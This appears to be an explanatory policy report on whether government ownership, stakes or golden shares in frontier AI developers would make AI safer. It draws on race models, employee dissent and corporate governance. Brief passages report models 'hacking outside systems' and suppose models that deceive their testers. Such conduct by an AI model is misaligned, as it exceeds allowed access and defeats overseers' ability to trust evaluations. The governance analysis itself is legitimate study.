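Staff at frontier AI developers have been unusually open about their worries. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. A copy of the signatory list made that day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter signed anonymously.

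Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so it was hardly a revolt against management. In the comments, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", and Jon Wolverton of Google wrote that competition leads companies to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed despite being deeply wary of how any government might use such powerful technology.

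Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to develop such capabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that the danger was real. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our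 lives”*.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and other researchers would give very different ones. The figure is weaker evidence about culture than the fact that two senior employees could say this publicly about their employer.

David Robinson helped write OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches before leaving the company in the autumn. The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* describes his complaint that OpenAI releases systems and then strengthens safeguards when problems appear. Robinson wanted developers to work more like nuclear plants and airports, and thought culture mattered more than specific rules. He felt he should have stayed to push for change but found it nearly impossible at the company's pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety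 culture is broken*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources for Axios' report that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several called them out of touch with the risks. These allegations are hard to check because the sources are anonymous and outsiders don't know how many of their colleagues agree. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Both companies have delayed or shelved models.

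This evidence suggests that staff at the leading developers notice and report hazards. They mostly complain that they aren't heard and that work doesn't stop. Many blame competition between companies and countries, which public ownership of one company wouldn't remove. Profit also plays a part, and a state owner might do better in that respect.

### What classification would do to dissent

Almost everything in the previous few paragraphs is public because nobody had classified it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept similar dissent secret. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, after learning that Germany wasn't close to a bomb, and had to agree not to discuss his reasons with colleagues. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender.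 The petition went through official channels and probably never reached Truman. When Szilard tried to publish it after the bombings, the army classified it.

Modern law gives dissenters more options, but few of them allow public disclosure. The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes the main intelligence agencies and doesn't protect anyone who gives classified information to the press. Staff can take classified information to an inspector general or to Congress's intelligence committees. A researcher who lost a clearance could lose access to the whole field. Since 2012 a presidential directive has forbidden agencies to withdraw clearances as punishment for using these channels, but courts rarely review the merits of a clearance decision.

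Resigning from a nationalised lab wouldn't restore an employee's right to speak either. Former intelligence officers must submit their writing for review before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped its threat to Kokotajlo's shares after bad publicity.

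Under rules like these, Coxon could still have resigned, but Hubinger probably could not have replied in public, and Axios' sources might have faced prosecution. The intelligence committees might have learned more than Axios did, because staff could have shown them the actual test results. Whether that made anyone safer would depend on the committees understanding the results and acting on them.

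State ownership doesn't have to mean classification. NASA did most of its shuttle work openly, which is partly why two public inquiries could examine its decisions in detail. A state AI laboratory could classify its model weights and the details of cyberattacks while publishing its safety tests and letting staff discuss them. Private developers can also be secretive. According to Mills, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would make the public even more dependent on leaks. Sharma and Monalisa, writing in The Indian Express, argue that the public shouldn't have to rely on employees speaking out.

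### Whether researchers would stay

A takeover would also change who works at the laboratory. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on how AI is used, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Some of them would presumably refuse to work for a government-owned developer, but the number who left could be far smaller than the number who signed, because signing a letter is much easier than leaving a job.

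Others might have no choice, because security clearances are normally for American citizens. Coxon, for example, is British. The think tank MacroPolo found that among leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, but a strict clearance rule would exclude many researchers. Most civil service salaries also stop at around $200,000, a small fraction of what leading AI researchers earn. Paying researchers through a contractor, as the weapons laboratories do, would help with this, but they would still need clearances.

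Some researchers might prefer to work on a state project. The Manhattan Project recruited many of the world's best physicists, though it did so during a war. Coxon believes that no company can build human-level AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. His view supports government involvement, which regulation could also provide.

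The effect on safety depends on which researchers leave. If those most willing to object go first, the laboratory loses the people it relies on to report concerns, and those who remain may agree with each other more easily. Researchers who object can currently move to a competing employer instead of staying silent or quitting the field. Coxon, for example, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. If the government merged the developers into one national laboratory, an unhappy researcher would have to stay, leave the field or go abroad.

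## How ownership changes competition and speed

Merging the developers into one national laboratory would end the race between companies, which many of their staff blame for rushed safety work. Regulation could also slow that race if every company had to follow the same rule. Which of the two works better depends on why developers race.

### Why rivals cut safety

Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, $s$, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability $s$, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

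Let $n$ be the number of teams, and let their skill vary between 0 and $\mu$. Let $e$ stand for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But the team is also $\varepsilon$ more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which it does with probability $1/n$. The two effects balance when

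$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{or}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

Teams take full precautions if $\mu$ is at least $en$, where $n$ is the number of teams. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2.

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. With $\mu = 1$, five companies that only mildly mind losing to each other ($e = 0.3$) would choose a safety level of 0.67, while two hostile governments ($e = 1$) would choose 0.5. So replacing a race between companies with a race between states could increase the danger, even with fewer competitors.

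### How strong the pressure to race is

Gan (2026) tries to quantify this pressure in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper models three labs moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, which usually lowers the total risk.

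Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the risk before a lab will accept it, and calls this amount the hurdle. If one rule sets the pace for the whole industry, and aims to maximise the labs' joint value, the hurdle is just $r$, the monthly rate at which the labs discount later profits. For one of $N$ racing labs it is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the lab that wins commercial leadership, and $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning that leadership. Gan sets $N = 3$, $r = 0.25$ per cent, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$.

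| Source of pressure | Formula | Size, per cent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting: later profits are worth less | $r$ | 0.25 |
| Shared hazard: each lab counts only a third of the risk its speed adds | $(N-1)r$ | 0.50 |
| Contest: a faster lab takes the prize from its rivals | $\kappa(N-1)\pi$ | 7.5 |
| Total | $Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$ | 8.3 |

The racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6 per cent. If the chance at full speed is only 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent.

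These figures describe a scenario, and nobody has measured the contest. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and set $\kappa$ to the value that makes the labs in the model race that fast. But real labs might race because they think the danger is small. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 per cent, discounting and the shared hazard would explain the assumed speed without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers, which ask a somewhat different question, give medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

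The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule also depends on whether the contest or the shared hazard is removed first. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap, but removing it second closes only 39 per cent. The average of the two is 65 per cent, which falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent.

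A single lab can't achieve much by slowing down. If one lab adopts the common rule's pace, the other two reduce the share of their computing power they use for capability from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three labs to the rule.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord of September 2026 and concludes that the Accord won't slow the race, because it audits safety but doesn't limit speed. If the Accord persuaded every lab to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, up from 5 per cent, the racing labs would still put all the rest into capability. In the model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, whereas the same share for safety under a common rule would bring it down to 4 per cent.

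### The number of competitors

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing labs and 81 per cent with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed.

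When the number of competing firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects the technology to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well try to win. This would also explain why AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that applies to everyone eases the pressure on each of them to keep up.

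Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. It also makes the outcome safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous if there are more. This gives some support for combining a few developers and funding them well. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can improve the outcome by entering the race alongside private firms, because the firms respond by becoming more cautious. A government could therefore try to slow the race without taking over any company, provided it could resist trying to win.

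### Whether rivals could slow down by themselves

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would both pause without government involvement.

In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$, and each firm can develop its technology at any speed from 0 to 1. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, and it would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ as its own technology improves and shrinks at rate $\beta$ as its rival's does. Let $d$ be the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. The outcome depends on where $d$ falls:

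- If $d < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms race, and an agreement to keep pace with safety would break down.
- If $d$ lies between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, the firms might race or might hold back. Either pattern is stable once both expect it.
- If $d > (1-g)\alpha$, holding back is stable and unlimited racing is not.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so both patterns are possible at $d = 0.9$. In one example with these values, a leader whose rival is determined to race earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it briefly slows down and 0.3448 if it races too. Both firms would prefer to hold back together, but neither can bring that about alone.

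How strict a rule needs to be depends on which of these situations developers are in. In the middle range of danger, each firm mainly needs assurance that the others will comply. At lower levels, every firm gains by breaking the rule, so the rule needs inspections and penalties. The labs in Gan's model also gain by breaking it, even though the danger is very high, so the two models differ on how easily an agreement would hold.

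Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a firm can improve its internal models for a time $L$ before its rival sees the results, it can race secretly and gain a lead of $L(1-g)$, which it can keep even after the rival finds out. In the middle range of danger, firms may therefore hold back only if $L$ is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to report on unreleased models. $L$ would get longer if Anthropic and OpenAI kept their frontier models for internal use, as some of their staff have discussed.

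Whether firms stop racing also depends on trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm's decision to stop is permanent. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or doubt that it ever would, both may race until disaster. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

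Armstrong and his co-authors were more pessimistic about openness. In their model, teams always take the least risk when nobody knows anyone's skill, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. But teams in the model choose a safety level only once, so they can't respond if a rival breaks an agreement. Real developers make new decisions every few months, which is a reason to prefer the later models on this point.

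### A shareholder in every rival

Economists call it common ownership when the same investor holds shares in competing firms. Someone who owns shares in only one airline wants it to take passengers from the others, but someone with equal shares in every airline gains nothing when passengers switch, and loses money if the airlines cut fares to attract them. A public fund with shares in every AI developer would likewise have little interest in which one won, and it would suffer from any risk that one of them imposed on the rest.

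Gan's formula can be extended to include this. Suppose a lab's managers give each dollar of a rival's value a weight of $w$, compared with 1 for their own. The hurdle becomes

$$\frac{Nr + (1-w)\,\kappa(N-1)\pi}{1 + w(N-1)}.$$

At $w = 0$ this is the ordinary race, and at $w = 1$ it equals $r$, as under a common rule. At $w = 0.25$ the hurdle is 4.25 per cent a month, about half the original. (The extension is an illustration and is not in Gan's paper.)

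Managers have little reason to consider rivals' interests unless their shareholders can influence them. A passive fund of the kind Kalash recommends would share in the profits. Its lack of influence would make it politically safe, but for the same reason it probably wouldn't slow the race. A fund that voted half the shares of every company, as under Senator Sanders's bill, could slow the race considerably.

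Economists disagree about whether common ownership affects competition. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that common ownership had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline evidence and concluded that the pattern came from the airlines' market shares, not from who owned them. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were consistent with each company maximising only its own profits.

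Critics also ask how a fund with a small stake would get managers to compete less. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) offer one answer. Companies whose shareholders also own their rivals tie managers' pay less closely to performance, so managers have less reason to compete even if nobody tells them to hold back. All this evidence concerns established industries and offers little insight into a race to develop a dangerous technology.

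AI developers already share many owners. WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026) counted about 90 investors with money in both companies, including roughly a third of Anthropic's backers. According to the newsletter Aroko, MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies still race each other, but many of these stakes are probably too small to influence managers, and nobody knows how fast the companies would move if they had separate owners.

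### Four arrangements compared

The table applies Gan's model to four arrangements, with a foreign rival added to the last. Only the figures for unregulated rivals and for one rule come directly from the paper's main comparison.

| Arrangement | Hurdle, per cent a month | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated rivals | 8.3 | 18 | 75% |
| Rivals partly owned by one public fund ($w = 0.25$) | 4.25 | About 30 | About 47% |
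| Rivals under one rule on speed | 0.25 | 69 | 6% |
| Single state project, no foreign rival | 0.25 | 69 | 6% |
| Single state project, one equal foreign rival | 5.0 | 28 | 53% |

A single state project and a common rule give the same result in this model, so ending the domestic race doesn't require ownership. Ownership does have one practical advantage, because an owner can set the pace directly, while a regulator would have to check how each company uses its computing power. But the project's hurdle is its own discount rate, and a government that wanted results before an election might use a rate much higher than 0.25 per cent a month.

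The last row uses Gan's figures for two racing labs because the paper leaves out foreign competitors. A common rule that bound only American companies would face much the same problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that regulation can sometimes control a race within a country but is much harder to apply beyond its borders.

Drug companies compete fiercely, but none may sell a new drug before testing it, so none gains by skipping the tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that liability, insurers and patients' own preferences also reward safe medicines, and that AI lacks most of these incentives. Approval rules also limit only what companies sell, so they would slow an AI race less if the main benefit came from using new models internally.

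Gan finds one other way to match the pace under the common rule, which is for every lab to publish its capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own work. In practice, labs would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read the findings they published.

### The case for a single project

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) discusses the race between companies as one of several considerations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. A single project might reduce racing within the West and use computing power more efficiently. It would also give thieves fewer targets.

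Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a foreign intelligence service is harder. A government could help a single project reach the highest levels, but it might also be able to protect several private companies.

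In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher compare an American national project with lightly regulated private companies. They rate the risk of misuse as low under the national project and high under the companies, because one project can apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep its models from spreading. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both, and the risk of war as higher under the national project. These ratings are their judgements, and they would prefer an international halt to either option.

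### The case against it

A single project also leaves no other developer to limit the damage if it fails. Suppose each project has a 20 per cent chance of a serious failure, independent of the others. With three projects, the chance that at least one fails is 49 per cent, but the chance that all three fail is under 1 per cent. Three projects are therefore worse than one if a single stolen or uncontrolled model is enough for a catastrophe, but much better if a safe developer could protect the world from another's failure. People who disagree about how many projects there should be often disagree about which of these is true.

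Having several separate projects also lets researchers compare them. If one company's models deceive their testers and another's don't, researchers can look for differences in how the companies trained them. A national laboratory could run rival teams, but the same managers would choose the methods and judge the results.

Hadshar and Davidson say a single project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive. That could be an advantage for someone worried about speed, at least within the United States. A single project's effect on the race with China is uncertain. Combining its computing power might give the United States a long enough lead to slow down safely, but China might respond by speeding up. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, describes the overall balance as very unclear. It tentatively guesses that one project would be worse, mainly because it would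 concentrate power.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a stronger objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that the usual reason for a national race is self-defeating. If superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has good reason to attack before it loses the race, so racing risks war. A state that avoided war could still lose control of the AI. If it kept control, whoever ran the system might have enough power to end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

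On this view, informed governments are in a trust dilemma, where each would rather hold back as long as the other does. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where reassurance and monitoring may be enough. The argument depends on governments believing all three dangers are real. A government that feared defeat but not loss of control would still want to race.

### Belfield's allied partnership

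Belfield proposes a project shared between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with an agreed pilot, grow if the pilot worked, later absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Members would get access to advanced chips, which gives countries and companies a reason to join. Belfield argues that such a project would be more legitimate and less threatening than one run by a single state or by large technology companies.

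Allies could restrain a US government that wanted to take risks, a check that a purely national project would lack. But they would have to agree on every important decision, and an American-led alliance that controlled the best chips might look to China like an even larger national project. The plan also relies on frontier models continuing to need enormous numbers of chips, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms could make the plan much less attractive.

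### How rival states might read a takeover

No country has nationalised a leading AI developer, so the best evidence about foreign reactions comes from smaller steps. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington puts national security above a company's safety rules. American analysts often see Beijing's influence over Chinese developers as effective nationalisation. Each government can therefore treat the other's controls as military preparation, even when those controls are meant for safety.

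China has less need for a formal takeover because it can already direct companies through permits, state purchasing and access to computing power. A takeover could also drive away researchers and slow their work. But The Cairo Review expects that Beijing would consider tougher measures if American developers crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies whose interests differed from its own. An American takeover meant to slow development could make Beijing more worried about such a breakthrough, unless Washington let China verify that development had slowed.

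Tighter American control could also lead customers to choose foreign models. When Washington restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave foreign users a reason to prefer Chinese models they could download and keep. A national project that withheld dangerous models might therefore help developers outside its control.

### The state as owner, customer and competition authority

A government that owns shares in AI developers gains when they charge high prices. As a customer it wants low ones, and as a competition authority it is supposed to stop companies from overcharging everyone else. Suppose a public fund owns 20 per cent of every developer, and the government buys a tenth of what they sell. A competition case that lowered prices by $10 billion a year would cost the fund $2 billion and save the government $1 billion as a customer. The state would lose $1 billion by enforcing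 the law, while other customers would gain $9 billion. (The figures are invented.)

During the Depression, the United States government owned shares in thousands of banks that it also supervised, and after 2008 it owned most of General Motors while setting fuel-economy rules for cars. Scenarica's *The Shareholder's Brake* argues that in nearly every case where the government both owned and regulated a company, it was a passive owner but quietly let its interest as a shareholder outweigh its duty as a regulator. General Motors doesn't fit that claim very well, because the government tightened fuel-economy standards considerably while it held the shares.

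The separate, passive fund that Kalash recommends would reduce this conflict. A fund with enough influence to slow the race could make the conflict worse, because the fund could also use that influence to discourage developers from competing on price.

Private agreements to slow down raise a similar problem, since agreements between rivals to limit what they produce can violate competition law. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that this may raise competition concerns. American law already lets courts weigh the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, and Gan suggests separating agreements about safety and research speed from agreements about prices or output. A speed limit set by Congress would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law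 instead of making an agreement with each other.

A single state project might escape competition law altogether. In *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court held that nobody could sue the Postal Service under federal antitrust law, because it was part of the government. The state would also lose its choice of suppliers. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, it could still buy from OpenAI.

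## What a government shareholder does to board decisions

A government that buys shares in a developer usually leaves the board in charge. The effect on safety then depends on what the law allows directors to consider, who can replace them, and which decisions reach them.

### What directors may lawfully weigh

Delaware law governs the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as those of most large American companies. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, but this leaves them room for caution. Courts don't second-guess directors who informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and honestly believed that a decision would benefit the company. If a board held back a model for six months because an accident could ruin the company's reputation, a shareholder who sued over the lost sales would almost certainly lose.

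Directors run into legal trouble when they stop claiming that their decisions will benefit shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had set up a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect the site's community-minded culture. A Delaware court struck the defence down because a for-profit company could not pursue that aim at its shareholders' expense.

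OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. They can therefore justify delaying a release without showing that the company will later recover the lost money. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* cites the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who says Twitter's directors had a duty to take Elon Musk's high takeover offer seriously, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors might have had to consider more than the price.

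The law allows a board to be very cautious but requires little caution of it. Courts accept any balance that an informed, disinterested board could reasonably strike. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, so outsiders harmed by a model cannot. The shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. If the federal government held 5 per cent of OpenAI, it could ask a court whether the board had properly considered the public. It would probably lose, but the case might reveal internal documents.

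### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which then held about 26 per cent of the shares. The Foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors, however many shares it holds.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, set conditions for allowing the change. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of making sure that human-level AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's safety and security committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own standards. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but attends the company's board meetings only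 as an observer.

These safety powers are stronger than the law on public benefit corporations requires. But when the arrangement began, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the two bodies were hardly separate. The committee also depends on what staff and managers tell it. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

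OpenAI's history also gives a reason to doubt that formal powers determine what a board does. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors had full legal authority to do this and no duty to make money for investors. Altman was back five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees who held valuable shares, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes. Investors who could withdraw money and employees who could leave had overruled the directors. A government can withdraw contracts and permits, so its influence over a board may have little to do with how many shares it owns.

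### Anthropic's trust and founders

Two shares largely determine who controls Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds one that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold the other through Founder LLC. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, this share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and a majority of the seven decides how to cast them. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder also has about 1.6 per cent of the votes through ordinary shares after the November 2026 listing. If all seven agree, they have about 61 per cent of the votes.

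According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the founders' joint share keeps 50.1 per cent of the vote however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. A government could therefore buy every ordinary share on the market and the founders could still outvote it.

The trust's majority on the board probably depends on the founders' cooperation. HeadTopics reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. thezvi adds that the founders and employees can overrule the trust by voting together, and considers the trust a good governance body but not really an AI safety body.

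The trust has no direct power over releases either. It cannot dismiss the chief executive and must work through the directors it elects, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

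Anthropic has protected itself from shareholders who might object to caution by warning in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. Investors would struggle to argue later that it had misled them. Altman seems more worried about the stock market. Basu reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

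### The White House Accord's board committee

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 calls for every signatory, including companies without a trust or a foundation, to have an independent board committee on safety. The committee is the last of the accord's four layers. The first three are internal controls, meant partly to keep models from hacking into other systems; a team that checks those controls; and an outside auditor. The committee must ensure that the company deals with the problems the other layers report.

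The duties Infosecurity Magazine describes for the committee do not include stopping a release, which OpenAI's committee can already do. The committee also may not be independent at a company with a controlling shareholder. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could replace any director who disagreed with him.

The accord sets no penalties and names no supervisor, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment, though it might also face a lawsuit if it had told investors it was complying. The accord allows for its measures to become law later. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility.

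### Ten per cent of Intel

The US government's stake in Intel is the model for many proposals about AI. In August 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares, about 9.9 per cent of the company, using money that earlier programmes had set aside for chip-making, according to Financial Express' *Trump asked Intel for 10% of the company*. Intel said the government would have no board seat and no special right to information, and would vote with the board on most matters.

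A shareholder that always supports the board makes it harder for anyone else to replace the directors. A government that held shares in an AI developer and voted this way would strengthen the current directors, whether cautious or reckless. Without a board seat, officials would learn no more about unreleased models than any other investor.

One term of the Intel deal gives the board a reason not to sell the company's factories. The government can buy up to 5 per cent more of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent. Mike Dolan, a Reuters columnist, noted in June 2026 that Intel's value had risen fivefold since the deal. Selling the factories would therefore let the government buy shares far below their market price, at other shareholders' expense. A similar penalty could discourage an AI developer from publishing the weights of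 a dangerous model, though nobody seems to have proposed one.

The government also influenced Intel without using its votes. Two weeks before it acquired its stake, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Intel then agreed to the deal, and the chief executive kept his job.

### A golden share in US Steel

The US government's golden share in US Steel gives it no share of the profits, but the company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer jobs abroad, cut the investment its Japanese buyer promised, or close certain plants early. The directors still run the company within those limits.

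Whether such a share would make an AI developer safer depends on which decisions it covers. A veto over publishing model weights would let the state prevent an irreversible mistake. A veto over withdrawing a model, or over refusing a government customer, would let the state override a developer's caution. With the latter, the Pentagon could have stopped Anthropic from ruling out autonomous weapons. The government used its US Steel share to keep an unprofitable plant running, which shows how a veto can force a company to continue with something as well as to stop. (Chinese state bodies hold special shares in some technology companies too.)

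A government can't use a golden share to make a developer do safety research. However, officials can bargain with the share by offering to approve one decision in exchange for something that isn't on the list of decisions requiring their consent.

### The talks about stakes in AI developers

Altman suggested government stakes in AI companies to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to an anonymous person familiar with the matter quoted in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies* (Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary). The companies would have donated shares to start a public fund. By July 2026 OpenAI was reportedly discussing a stake of 5 per cent, worth about $42.6 billion at the time. According to Financial Express's summary of a Financial Times report, the plan aimed to ease tensions with an administration that had delayed the launch of some advanced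 models. Anthropic said it had not discussed a stake.

TIME (2026) interviewed Trump on 28 September, the day before the accord. He said no when asked whether he would nationalise the leading AI developers. When asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026). He also said the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion, and repeated that regulation could put AI companies out of business.

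A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would not let the government elect any directors, because the Foundation appoints all of them. The stake would mainly affect the government's incentives. A 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that such a stake would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow.

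The government already gains when companies profit, because it takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax. A 5 per cent stake would raise its share of a company's taxable profits only to about 25 per cent. But tax revenue comes from every company and attracts little attention, whereas the value of a stake in OpenAI would be reported in the news. A president who boasts about gains on the government's stake in Intel may not want to announce a safety decision that wipes out the gains on its stake in an AI developer.

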